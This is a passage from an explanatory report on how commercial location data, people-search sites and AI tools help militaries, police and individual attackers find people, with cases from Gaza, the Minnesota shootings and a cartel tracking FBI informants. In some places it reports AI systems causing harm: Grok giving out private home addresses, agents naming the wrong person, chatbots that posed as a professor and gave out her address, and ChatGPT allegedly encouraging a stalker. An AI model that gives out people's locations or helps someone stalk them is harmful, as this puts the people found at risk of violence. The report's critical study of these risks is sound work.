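Those 49,950 people would probably not be a random sample of the city, because a classifier that reads posts is likely to flag people who write about the same things as the group, such as former members, relatives, scholars who study it and people who argue with it online. They would have no reason to think they were in danger, and nobody to ask for a correction.

Wen and Li also found that when the right person appeared in an agent's search results but the agent did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. One defence they tried was to replace true details in the interviews with plausible false ones. This cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but Wen and Li warn that sending an attacker to an unrelated person only shifts the harm.

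A wrong address can put people at risk even when the name is right. Seven of the addresses Grok gave Dupré's team were places where the person had once lived, so anyone who went there looking for that person might have found another family.

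## How states and armed forces use commercial data and AI

Armies and security services rarely publish what they do with personal data, so most of the evidence comes from contracts, leaks and answers to legislators. The strongest official statement that anyone has used commercial data against people comes from CENTCOM (2026), the US command responsible for the Middle East. In written answers to Congress on 14 April 2026, it acknowledged "multiple threat reports" that adversaries had exploited commercial location data to target or surveil its personnel in the region.

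The United States and Iran had just ended 38 days of open fighting. By late May, 13 American service members had died since the war began, according to NTD's *US Troops at Risk of Being Targeted Using Phone Location Data* (2026). In a letter to the Pentagon that month, the Democratic senator Ron Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress discussed reports that adversaries were using phone location data to target American personnel. They linked the reports to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and wrote that the Pentagon had never before confirmed such targeting in an active war zone.

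CENTCOM's own wording is weaker. Asked whether it had received reports of adversaries using the data to target its personnel, it answered yes but widened the phrase to "target or surveil", so some or all of the reports may concern surveillance alone. The reports could also be wrong. CENTCOM did not say how many it had, which country they concerned, how that country got the data or whether anyone was harmed. It told Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US armed forces, that it had nothing to add. Sherman infers that the adversary was probably Iran, because Iran was fighting the war, or if not, China or Russia.

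The US Navy made a broader claim in a July memo explaining why it disables advertising IDs on its devices. It described purchased location data as "frequently leveraged to track, profile, and target military and civilian personnel", but gave no example. Wyden and Harrigan (2026) attached the memo to a request for an official review.

Iran had plenty of other ways to find Americans. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) reports that mobile networks in the region blocked a wave of requests for the locations of particular phones. The requests exploited an old weakness in the system phone companies use to handle each other's customers abroad, and an analyst traced at least some of them to an Iranian operator. This kind of tracking doesn't involve a data broker. The newspaper also mentions human spotters, and hotel reviews and Facebook posts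 that some personnel wrote while deployed. *US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting* (Satter, 2026) reports that officials worried troops' own videos were helping Iran target bases. It is highly likely that Iran also used satellite imagery against large bases, according to The Space Review.

Some of this open-source work used AI. Sherman describes a Chinese company, MizarVision, that used it to catalogue aircraft and missile defences at American bases from a mix of Western and Chinese data. But the company sold the positions of equipment, not of named people, and a large air base is easy to find without phone data.

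American officials deny that phone data mattered much. After an Iranian drone injured two US service members at a hotel in Bahrain in early March, a CENTCOM spokesperson told NTD there was no reason to believe that phone location data had informed the attack. Another US official denied to the Financial Times that data tracking had played a significant role in attacks. Both had reason to play down a failure for which Congress was blaming the Pentagon, but neither CENTCOM in its answers nor the legislators in their letters identified a strike that relied on purchased data.

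Stars and Stripes reported that service members received messages, some through WhatsApp, that appeared to come from Handala Hack, a group linked to Iran. The senders claimed to be watching the troops and threatened them with drones and missiles. It is not known how they got the phone numbers. Hackers could have stolen them, but the senders could also have bought them. Brokers had sold the Duke team thousands of service members' mobile numbers for a few hundred dollars a file.

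### American purchases since 2016

The Pentagon has known about this risk since 2016, when a contractor, Mike Yeagley, showed senior officers of the Joint Special Operations Command that commercial data contained the movements of their own people. According to Wyden's letter, the contractor tracked phones from US bases that housed special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, which American and allied forces were reportedly using as a staging area. The journalist Jack Poulson, who later interviewed Yeagley, adds that the tracking began in a town where members of one such unit lived, near a base in North Carolina.

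The demonstration did not require names. The phones' presence at certain bases suggested who their owners were, and their later positions revealed a secret site. An enemy could have chosen and located targets in the same way.

Yeagley was also building a tool for the command. The tool, first called Locomotive, collected phone locations from advertising exchanges and could at one point track the entourage of Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, according to a book by the journalist Byron Tau that Poulson summarises. By 2019 Yeagley was warning officials in Washington about the risk from Grindr, a dating app that uses phones' GPS, according to Tau's *How the Pentagon Learned to Use Targeted Ads to Find Its Targets*.

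Wyden's letter cites reports that the Pentagon had bought location data from Muslim prayer apps and dating apps, and notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency buys Americans' location data and searches it without a warrant. Citizen Lab found that the Office of Naval Intelligence bought a year's access to the tracking product Webloc in 2021, and that an Army missile-defence command did the same in 2022. 404 Media obtained another Navy contract, for "global" data from an advertising company owned by a military contractor. The contract doesn't specify the kind of data, though earlier reporting had identified the company as part of the supply chain for phone location data.

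All these records document access to data. A contract shows that a unit could search the data, but it seldom shows whom the unit searched for or what it did next.

Buying the data conflicts with protecting troops from it, and the Pentagon put more effort into buying. In 2021 it told the Wall Street Journal that its policies protected personnel while letting it benefit from location technology where the risk was low. In 2024, the journalists who obtained the free German sample found 12,313 devices that seemed to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites used by Americans. Sherman argues that when governments leave gaps in privacy law for the sake of their own intelligence work, those gaps can become threats to national security. The German sample supports that argument because an American broker supplied it.

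### Products that turn advertising data into a tracking tool

Few police forces or intelligence services want to clean and merge raw location files themselves. According to CPJ, the French journalist Martin Untersinger reported in 2025 that more than a dozen companies sell them ready-made tools. The best-documented tool is Webloc, which Penlink sells as an add-on to its social media product, Tangles. Citizen Lab pieced together how it works from leaked sales documents, procurement records and freedom of information requests.

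A 2021 proposal to sell Webloc to the police of El Salvador offered constantly updated locations from 500 million devices worldwide. Customers could look up which devices had been at a place or where a device had been. The proposal described the system's purpose as finding the person behind a device. Another sales document promised updates every four to 24 hours, and a 2023 contract document mentions three years of past records. At the time, Webloc also displayed marketing data. One sample profile described a young man in Hungary as a regular commuter interested in basketball and luxury goods.

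These claims come from the seller, and sellers tend to choose flattering examples. The most detailed claims are five years old, and Citizen Lab could not assess the product's current coverage or accuracy.

Webloc's customers are better documented. Hungarian domestic intelligence has used Webloc since at least 2022, and the government bought six new licences in March 2026. ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, has a one-year contract for Webloc and Tangles worth up to $2.3 million. American police customers include Los Angeles and Elk Grove, both in California. Police in El Salvador used Webloc for about a year until January 2022. The government there has since arbitrarily detained more than 89,000 people, by Citizen Lab's count, but no evidence links Webloc to the mass detentions, which began after its last known use there.

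Penlink disputes the investigation. In a statement to CPJ, Penlink (2026) objected to "significant inaccuracies and mischaracterizations" and made several specific claims:

- Its data comes from providers that obtain users' consent through code in apps and remove sensitive places.
- Customers can't use its products to target people by occupation, affiliation or protected characteristics.
- It vets customers outside the United States, refuses those with a history of disregard for civil liberties, and forbids human rights abuses in its licence.

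Penlink told Citizen Lab (2026) that Webloc now holds only locations tied to device identifiers, without age, gender or interests. It also said that it complies with US state privacy laws and has registered as a data broker in several jurisdictions.

Some of Penlink's claims are hard to reconcile with the record. A 2025 company brochure advertises "demographic insights". Hungary is a surprising customer for a company that vets for civil liberties, because Citizen Lab had helped show in 2021 that Hungary used spyware on journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. The 2026 licences went through a local intermediary, so Penlink may have had less control over the sale, but it would still have had to ask who the final user was. The company didn't answer CPJ's question about whether its products use data from ad auctions. Its claim about occupations may be true of the search menu and still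 offer little protection, because a customer who can look up which phones were in a newspaper's office can find journalists without a category for them.

### The case for these tools and the case against

Penlink says its customers use its products to find kidnapped children, fight human and drug trafficking, and spot terrorist threats. Some police accounts indicate that the data can produce leads. In Tucson, Arizona, police investigating a series of thefts and burglaries searched for phones that had been near the scenes. One set of identifiers appeared at the same apartment after each crime, and the search also led police to the bar where the suspect worked. In Texas, an analyst looking for the driver of a car suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants narrowed the search to six phones that had been at both a checkpoint and a shop. The sheriff did not say whether this led to an arrest.

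Armies can argue that better information lets them attack the right people and spare everyone else. Kalyvas's account of why armed groups fall back on indiscriminate violence gives this argument some support.

One civil-liberties objection is that to find one burglar's phone, the police look through the movements of everyone who was nearby, usually without asking a judge. A 2023 internal report at the US Department of Homeland Security found that ICE and other parts of the department had broken federal law in buying such data. Another objection is that police start using the system for other purposes. Tucson bought it to investigate sex trafficking, but its police also used it to investigate a theft of cigarettes worth a few thousand dollars and to monitor protests during candidates' visits.

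Political opponents can become targets under any government. A 2020 training manual for Tangles used Black Lives Matter activists and a journalist as examples of people to monitor. A 2022 manual, written after a change of president, explained how to target people who had protested at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The department used Tangles to compile files on protesters in Portland, Oregon.

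Tracking can also do harm without an arrest. Poulson told CPJ that a source inside one of these companies panicked and broke off contact after realising that phone data could reveal their meeting. Tau spoke to someone who had been asked to track a White House reporter during Donald Trump's first term, though Tau doesn't know whether the attempt succeeded.

Secrecy makes it hard to judge the benefits. Of 44 British police forces that Citizen Lab asked about Webloc, 39 would neither confirm nor deny having it. When the Texas Observer contacted 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, nobody could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that the technology was either a huge waste of money or something the authorities were hiding from the courts. An analyst in one Arizona sheriff's office had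 used it only a few times, which fits the first explanation, but the Tucson case fits the second better. A few successful cases are not enough to justify searching the movements of whole populations, and the agencies that could supply better evidence have mostly chosen not to.

### Face search and AI analysis in the US military

In March 2026, the US Army's 1st Special Forces Command bought five one-year licences for Clearview AI's face search for $78,750, with options that could extend the deal to 2030, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*. In a memo, the Army argued that without Clearview it would be hard to "identify high-value targets" accurately enough. This shows that the Army wanted scraped photographs for identifying people it might act against. It doesn't prove that anyone used a match to kill, because special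 forces may want to capture, question or simply watch such targets.

The memo cites an accuracy of 99.85% and attributes it to NIST. Biometric Update traced the figure to a 2021 Clearview press release about a test on 12 million police mugshots. The Army's specification describes a collection of 50 billion images, about 4,000 times as many, so the test result is a poor guide to how often a soldier in the field would get the wrong name.

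Octaris, the intermediary in that sale, has a separate contract of about $1.2 million to build software called SOFOS for the Pentagon's AI office. SOFOS is meant to link identifiers and other details from public and commercial data, and to find patterns and associations among people and organisations of interest to the military. Biometric Update found no sign that SOFOS draws on Clearview's database, and cautions that the software is not a targeting system by itself.

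The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have also disputed limits on military use of general-purpose models. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

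Anthropic's condition on surveillance matters here because the government already has the data. An agency that buys Americans' location data can watch them on a large scale without intercepting anything, provided it has a way to analyze the data. A language model could do that analysis.

### Lavender and Israel's other systems in Gaza

The most detailed account of software that marks people for killing comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, described a system of the same name that ranked Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families.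 According to The Conversation's summary of the reports, a third system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), proposed buildings to bomb.

Anonymous intelligence officers told Abraham that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a few hundred of its choices by hand and judged about 90% correct. Some of the people it marked by mistake had only a loose connection to militants, or none. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it.

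By the standards of the experiments on inferring people's traits, that would be very accurate. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so the software would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of those who weren't militants, but the list would still have contained thousands of innocent people. The 90% figure may be too high, because the staff who checked the sample would have repeated some of the software's mistakes if they relied on the same intelligence.

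Officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was a man, according to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly marked because of his job, a relative or a phone that belonged to someone else.

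The Israeli army denies most of this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The army later said it was "completely false" that the systems choose targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law.

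Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Both sides also describe software that brings together intelligence about suspected militants for people to act on. They disagree about whether it predicted who was a militant and how carefully anyone checked the targets. Both accounts of the checking could be partly true, because officers can ignore a directive to check. Anonymous sources may be mistaken or have grievances, and an army accused of unlawful killing has a strong reason to deny it. Only an outsider with access to the system and the strike records could settle the disagreement.

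The data is less disputed, and none of it came from data brokers. Abraham's sources said that Lavender drew on Israel's mass surveillance of most of Gaza's population. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reports that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, has since trained a language model on large volumes of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages.

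Citizen Lab found LinkedIn records indicating that three Israeli military personnel had trained on Webloc, in 2022 and 2024. It knows of no confirmed use of the product in Israel, and the training is not evidence of use in Gaza. Khlaaf and her colleagues were right to treat Lavender as a warning about error-prone predictions from personal data, but Lavender used data that Israel held and could collect without having to buy it.

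### From purchase to attack

In the United States, the closest documented link between commercial personal data and lethal action is a purchase by a drone unit. Cox found in *Military Unit That Conducts Drone Strikes Bought Location Data From Ordinary Apps* that a wing of the Iowa Air National Guard paid just over $35,000 for a year's access to a tool showing which devices were in a chosen area at a given time. The wing flies armed Reaper drones overseas. Its spokesperson confirmed that the purchase was for missions abroad but declined to say how the unit would use the data.

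The contract proves that people who carry out strikes had the data, but it does not establish whether the data ever influenced a strike. The advertising trade publication AdExchanger describes Yeagley as an early advocate of using advertising data to find targets, "as in drone targets, not audience targets", which suggests that the data helped to choose or find people for the drones to kill. But the Iowa wing also gathers intelligence and flies reconnaissance, and a unit might buy phone data to learn when a road is busy or whether civilians are in a building.

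The strongest lead on Iranian use of commercial data comes from Iraqi Kurdistan. A US official told the Financial Times that people linked to Iran had abused commercial advertising databases to track phones there. A person familiar with the matter said that Iran was suspected of using advertising software to identify hotels where American government staff and contractors were staying. In the same war, Iran and its allied militias hit several hotels in Iraq and the Gulf, in some cases injuring US personnel and contractors. There is no evidence, however, that a search of advertising data led to a particular attack.

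The American response to the danger may have made phone data more useful to attackers. To protect its personnel, the United States moved some of them from well-known bases into hotels. An attacker can find a large base without phone data, but a cluster of American phones could reveal which hotel housed the personnel. The attacker wouldn't need to know who any of the guests were. Attacking that hotel would be selective violence against a group, with a target list made up of buildings rather than names.

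An attacker could also pick out a hotel without phone data. During the war a missile hit the Crowne Plaza in Manama, the capital of Bahrain. The US government's spending database listed several contracts under which the hotel provided lodging, laundry and other services to the Defense Department.

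## Attacks by individuals and criminal groups in which personal data played a part

Criminal cases usually produce better evidence of how an attacker found a victim than wars do, because police can seize notebooks and phones, and the defendant may confess. The table compares six criminal cases. Commercial data here means data sold by a company or a private investigator.

| Case | What the attacker already knew | Data obtained | Commercial? | Could the attacker have managed without it? |
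|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebecca Schaeffer, 1989 | Her name | Home address from motor vehicle records | Government record, obtained by a paid investigator | Perhaps not |
| Amy Boyer, 1999 | Her name and reportedly her home address | Her workplace | Yes | Probably |
| Mexican cartel, 2018 | That US officials worked at the embassy | Phone records, phone locations and city camera footage | Apparently not | Probably not |
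| Judge Esther Salas's family, 2020 | Her name and court | A dossier on her | Unproven | Unclear |
| Plot against Supreme Court justices, 2022 | Their names | Believed home addresses | Unproven | Unclear |
| Minnesota legislators, 2025 | Their names and party | Home addresses | Yes | Yes, for both families he shot |

AI is not known to have been used in any of these cases, although the public account of the cartel's methods doesn't explain how its hacker searched the camera footage.

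### The Minnesota shootings

In the early hours of 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, drove to the homes of four Democratic Minnesota legislators. He first shot Senator John Hoffman and his wife, Yvette, who both survived, and shot at their daughter, Hope. Nobody answered at the second house, because Representative Kristin Bahner and her family were on holiday. Near the third house, Senator Ann Rest's, a police officer who mistook him for a colleague approached his car, and he drove away. About 90 minutes after the first attack, he killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House, and her husband, Mark, at their home. The Justice Department's *After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers* says that police found notebooks in his car that listed dozens of officials, often with their home addresses.

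Boelter's notebooks listed more than 45 officials, "mostly or all Democrats", according to an FBI affidavit. One notebook also listed 11 people-search services, according to *Data Brokers Are a Killer's Best Friend* (Uren, 2025). A search warrant quoted in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Live* (2025) describes further names, including politicians from other states and lawyers at prominent firms. Boelter had written spouses' names and the number of children next to some of the politicians' names.

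He didn't need a data broker to choose these people, because anyone can look up who sits in a legislature and for which party. Court papers summarised in FOX 9's *Minnesota lawmaker shootings* describe him as preoccupied with the balance of power in the legislature. Prosecutors say he knew that killing everyone he meant to kill that night would have shifted that balance in both chambers. Deletion services may remove a legislator's address from the web, but they can't hide that the person holds office. Senator Erin Maye Quade was in the notebooks too, although FOX 9's *Hortman assassination has legislators feeling exposed, looking for change* reports that she had used such services to scrub her details.

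When Boelter pleaded guilty to all six federal charges on 11 June 2026, he admitted in court that he had used people-finder websites to get the lawmakers' home addresses, according to MPR News' *Boelter pleads guilty in lawmaker attacks, agrees to two life sentences* (2026). For a year before that, it was uncertain whether he had used the sites he listed. He had put ticks or a star next to some of them and noted that others were "not free", so he had probably at least looked at them. But 404 Media warned that the list did not prove he had found any address that way, and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *What are ‘people search’ websites* (2025) also left the question open.

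Boelter made that admission while his own lawyer took him through the facts line by line, and Associated Press' *Man pleads guilty to killing a top Minnesota Democrat and her husband* (2026) reports that he repeatedly answered "yes". Prosecutors also had a legal reason to establish that he went online, since a federal stalking charge can rest on internet use. Neither point gives much reason to doubt his admission, which is good evidence that he used such sites but doesn't show which site supplied which address.

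It also doesn't show that he needed them. Hortman's address was on her campaign website. She used her home as her campaign address, so state law required her to print it on all her campaign materials. Hoffman's address was on his official legislative page. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that most other legislators' addresses had also been on state websites for years, until officials took them down on the day of the shootings.

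Boelter could have found the home addresses of both families he shot for free without people-search sites, so a rule covering only those sites would barely have made the families harder to find. The sites may have been more useful for finding the other people in his notebooks, because lawyers and politicians in other states weren't on Minnesota's legislative pages. The sites may also have saved him time, but he spent months identifying and stalking his targets, so a few extra hours would probably not have stopped him.

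The same argument applies to the official websites. If the legislature had never published an address, Boelter could still have got it from the people-search sites. Because either source was enough, the operator of each can truthfully say that removing it would have changed nothing, but this is a poor excuse. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said soon after the shootings that Congress needed no more proof "that people are being killed based on data for sale". The guilty plea supports his claim that the data was used, but it doesn't show that the attacks depended on the data being for sale.

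Removing legislators' addresses from official sources proved difficult. Minnesota's campaign finance board removed street addresses from documents on its site on the day of the attack, but Axios' *Minnesota shootings spotlight growing safety risks facing lawmakers* (2025) found that some legislators' addresses were still in other public filings. The Minnesota House's *Legislators’ addresses could be stripped from campaign documents* describes a later bill to remove addresses from campaign reports. Members proposed 13 amendments to cover other documents containing addresses, from nominating petitions to lobbyists' gift reports.

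Boelter's information was also limited. A people-search profile gives an address but doesn't show whether anyone is home, and Bahner survived because she was away. He might have learned that from phone location data. A ban on selling location data but not addresses would therefore not have protected the Hortmans, but it could protect someone in Bahner's position from a better-informed attacker.

On 23 July 2026 a federal judge sentenced Boelter to two consecutive life terms plus 40 years (Schmidt and Lauer, 2026, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life*). Prosecutors had agreed not to seek the death penalty in return for his plea. He also faces eight state charges, including the attempted murder of Bahner. His first hearing on those charges was due on 3 August, and no trial date was expected to be set that day (Judd, 2026, *Boelter Makes First State Court Appearance In Hennepin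 County*). A state trial could still reveal where he got each address.

### Earlier attacks that led to laws and rulings

In 1989, a stalker murdered Rebecca Schaeffer, a young actress he knew from television. He had hired a private investigator, who got her address from a state motor vehicle department. Although the record was the government's, a stranger could buy the address through a commercial intermediary. There was no web to search at the time, and he paid a professional, which suggests that he had no easy way of finding her himself. Congress restricted access to driver records in 1994.

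The murder of Amy Boyer, aged 20, is the clearest of these cases because her killer's purchases are on record. According to an earlier Lawfare article that Uren quotes, he bought her date of birth from an online information broker for $20, her Social Security number for $45 and a search on that number for $30. The search returned her home address, which he reportedly already had, but he still needed her workplace. The broker failed to find it on the first attempt and refunded his money. It then charged $109 for a second attempt, in which an employee phoned Boyer and lied to her to get the answer. The successful purchases cost him $204 in total. In October 1999 he drove to her workplace and shot her, then himself.

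He could presumably have gone to her home instead, or followed her from there to work, so he might have killed her even without the broker's data, though it determined where he did so. The broker also obtained a fact that was in no database by deceiving the victim for a customer whose motives it evidently hadn't checked. New Hampshire's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that people who sell such information can owe a duty of care to the person it concerns, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

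In July 2020 Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer who had brought a case before the federal judge Esther Salas, attacked her family at home, killing her only child, Daniel, and critically wounding her husband. He had already murdered a rival lawyer, and had compiled a dossier on Salas and a list of other possible targets. Salas later wrote that judges' addresses could "be purchased online for just a few dollars", along with photographs of their homes and their number plates. Her statement is good evidence that this information was on sale, but it doesn't establish where Den Hollander got his. After the attack, New Jersey and Congress passed laws to shield judges' addresses.

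In a court filing on the 2022 plot against members of the US Supreme Court, the Justice Department (2025) said that the defendant had searched the internet for the homes of four justices and saved a map marking where they were believed to live. The defendant wrote of "shooting for 3" assassinations, and went to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's street with a pistol before phoning the police. The filing's account of the searches doesn't show that anybody sold the addresses, because an internet search can lead to a newspaper story or a property record as well as a people-search site.

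According to the Lawfare article, abusers have for decades bought people-search profiles to hunt down, assault and even murder their victims. These sites are more likely to be an attacker's only source of personal details when the target is a private citizen than when the target is one of these officials. A former partner who has moved away in secret has no campaign website, and her abuser may know nobody who will reveal her new address. Restricting the trade would probably help people like her more than it would help politicians, who attract most of the attention to it.

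Some companies also reveal addresses without selling them. According to 404 Media, the phone company Verizon gave a customer's information, including an address, to her stalker in 2023, who then drove there with a knife. 404 Media separately found that violent criminals and hackers could buy almost any American's details for $15 from automated services, which drew on commercial data that people had provided when they opened credit cards.

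### A cartel and the FBI's informants

The main public account of a drug cartel using surveillance data to identify informers is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), which examined how well the FBI protects its work from surveillance technology. In 2018, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI assistant legal attaché. The hacker then used the attaché's phone number to obtain the phone's call records and locations, and used the city's cameras to see whom the attaché met. According to the case agent, the cartel intimidated some of these potential sources and witnesses and killed others.

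The cartel wanted to harm whoever was helping the FBI, and it used data on the attaché's movements for all three of an attacker's tasks: working out whom to suspect, what they looked like and where they went. This method didn't depend on the informers making mistakes with their own phones. The cartel found its suspects by watching one official, whereas Kalyvas argued that armed groups depend on civilians to denounce one another. The method must also produce errors, since a diplomat meets many people who aren't informers.

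Most of this data was probably not commercial. The cameras belonged to the city. The audit doesn't reveal whether the hacker got the call records by breaking into a phone company, bribing an employee or buying them. Reuters first published *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) under a headline about hacked phones, then changed the headline to refer to phone data. A ban on selling app or advertising data would have prevented none of this unless the phone locations came from that market, and nothing in the audit suggests they did.

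The evidence is much weaker than in the Minnesota case. The account comes from one person with ties to the cartel and the agent who handled the case. The audit gives no names or death toll, and its purpose was not to investigate murders. But the FBI had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, and the inspector general considered the account solid enough to publish. The audit also warns that commercially available technology has made this kind of surveillance easier than ever for criminal groups.

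### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

Kidnappers who want cryptocurrency have to find people who own a lot of it, and a person's house or car may not show this. A cryptocurrency company's customer file can help them choose a victim and find the address. In 2020 hackers published the names, postal addresses and phone numbers of about 270,000 customers of Ledger, a French maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency. In May 2025 the US exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff abroad to copy customers' records. The records covered almost 70,000 people and included home addresses and account balances.

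The second file is more dangerous than the first because it includes balances. A buyer of a storage device might own $50 of cryptocurrency or $5 million, so a kidnapper who had only addresses would often pick someone with little to steal.

A kidnapping can follow a data leak without the kidnappers having used the leaked data. In January 2025 a gang took David Balland, one of Ledger's founders, from his home in central France and cut off one of his fingers before police freed him. His role in the company was public, so the gang didn't need a leaked customer file to choose him, and France's company register published many directors' home addresses. Other victims have been open about their wealth online or have friends who talk about it. To establish a link, investigators would need to find the leaked file on a suspect's device or get a confession.

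Neither company put this data up for sale, so rules on data brokers would not cover it. Limits on how long companies may keep data could have helped Ledger's customers, since a shop doesn't need an address for years after delivering a parcel. They would help an exchange's customers less, because anti-money-laundering laws require exchanges to identify their customers.

### Published lists of officials

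Some lists of named people are public, and their compilers say they want accountability, not violence. Many US immigration officers wear masks at work, and in 2025 an activist group led from the Netherlands said it had used AI and face search to identify some of them.

Homeland Security officials complain that naming immigration officers exposes them and their families to attack, and point to a steep rise in assaults and threats against officers. Those figures are weak evidence about lists, because many of the assaults happen during arrests, when the attacker doesn't need a name. But the complaint doesn't depend on the figures. The Minnesota case shows that a man can use a list of public officials to go to their homes, and some people are plainly angry enough with immigration officers to want to hurt them.

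Activists answer that the officers are public servants who use force, and that nobody can sue or file a complaint against an officer whose name is unknown. Police in many places wear a name or number for this reason. If officers displayed a number, people could complain about them without learning their names, and would have less reason to search for their faces. But a number is only useful to people who trust the agency to investigate, and many of these activists doubt that it would.

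An officer's name is enough for a complaint, while a home address mainly helps someone who wants to turn up at the door. In the United States, publishing only the name gives officers less protection than it should, because people-search sites sell the address to anyone who has the name. The argument that naming officers serves accountability would be stronger in a country without such sites.

Face search already produces false matches, and software that fills in the hidden part of a masked face adds guesswork. A person whom activists wrongly name as an officer may receive the same threats as a real one but have no agency to protect them.

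In a case tried in Los Angeles in February 2026, prosecutors accused activists of following an immigration officer home from work and publishing the address. They charged the activists under a federal law against revealing certain officials' personal details in order to threaten them or encourage violence. According to a Justice Department court filing (2026), one defendant wanted a private investigator to testify that the address could already be found online. That would not settle what the defendants intended. It would bear more on how much danger they added, and an address that hundreds of angry people have just seen is more dangerous than the same address on an obscure web page. Nobody had to buy data in this case either, since following a car was enough to find the address.

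### Attackers who use AI assistants

The tests of Grok showed that a chatbot could supply private people's home addresses. It is harder to learn whether attackers have asked chatbots for them. Two American stalking prosecutions involve chatbots in other roles. In early 2025, a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to stalking a university professor, partly by setting up chatbots that posed as her and gave strangers her address. He had been her friend, so he didn't need AI to find her. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged a Pennsylvania man with stalking 11 women and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him. He is accused of harassing women at gyms, where he could find them in person.

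As the Massachusetts case illustrates, a stalker who already has someone's address can use AI to send other people there, some of whom may be dangerous. Rules on data brokers and models that refuse to look up addresses would not prevent this. The companies running the chatbots could prevent it by stopping users from creating impersonations of private people.

Even if attackers use AI to find victims, few cases will probably be proven, because a request for someone's address looks much like an ordinary search and detectives may not think to ask for chat records. An attacker who can type a name into a people-search site also gains little from a chatbot. AI would help more when the attacker has only a username, a photograph or a few anonymous posts. If a suspect used a commercial assistant, the request may survive in the account or on the company's servers. That record should make such cases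 easier to prove than ones involving advertising data, which leaves nothing on the victim's phone.

### Why nobody can count these attacks

The cases above probably underrepresent gangs relative to lone attackers. Almost everything in them became known because someone was arrested, confessed or left papers behind. Boelter abandoned his handwritten research in a car. Had he memorised four addresses instead, the public might never have learned that he used a people-search site. The Supreme Court plot came to light because the plotter called the police. Attackers who escape take the evidence with them, and professional criminals are better at escaping than lone attackers.

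Reporting can also exaggerate the role of data. An attacker's list of people-search sites is striking evidence, so journalists and senators mention it whether or not the attacker needed it. Cases in which a killer followed the victim home rarely start a debate about privacy. Prominent victims get more coverage too, and their addresses are often public anyway.

Even a complete record of attacks would not show how many the data made possible. Removing commercial data would have prevented an attack only if the attacker used it, had no acceptable substitute, and would have given up without it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 of 100 attackers used the data, 12 of those 60 had no acceptable substitute, and 6 of those 12 would have given up. Removing the data would then have prevented 6 attacks, and counting all 60 would overstate its effect tenfold.

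Court records sometimes show whether an attacker used commercial data. They seldom show whether he could have found the same information elsewhere, because prosecutors do not need to prove this, and they can hardly ever show whether he would have given up without it. The attacker in the Minnesota case used such data, but that is not evidence that taking the sites down would have saved the Hortmans.

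Someone who looks for a judge's address, doesn't find it and loses interest leaves no police file. If hiding addresses prevents an attack, police records therefore look the same as if nobody had planned one. Failed searches would be the best evidence that hiding addresses works, but only the companies that run the search services could record them.

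## Deleting and hiding personal records

Someone whose address is already on sale can ask each company to remove it, pay a service to make the requests or, in California, send a single request that covers every registered broker. Judges, police officers and some abuse victims have further rights. Studies of these measures count the records that disappear, which isn't evidence that the measures prevent violence.

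### Opt-outs and paid removal services

No federal law gives Americans a general right to make people-search sites delete their records, but many sites accept deletion requests, voluntarily or under state law. Anyone who wants their records removed has to find each profile, fill in that site's form and check that the profile is gone. Removal services charge from $20 to more than $1,000 a year to do this.

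Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* describes a test of seven such services between May and September 2023. The testers searched 13 people-search sites for 32 volunteers in New York and California. They signed up four volunteers for each service, filled in the forms by hand for the remaining four, and searched the sites again after a week, a month and four months.

| Method | Price per year (July 2024) | Profiles gone within four months |
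|---|---|---|
| By hand | Free | 70% |
| Optery | $249 | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 4% |

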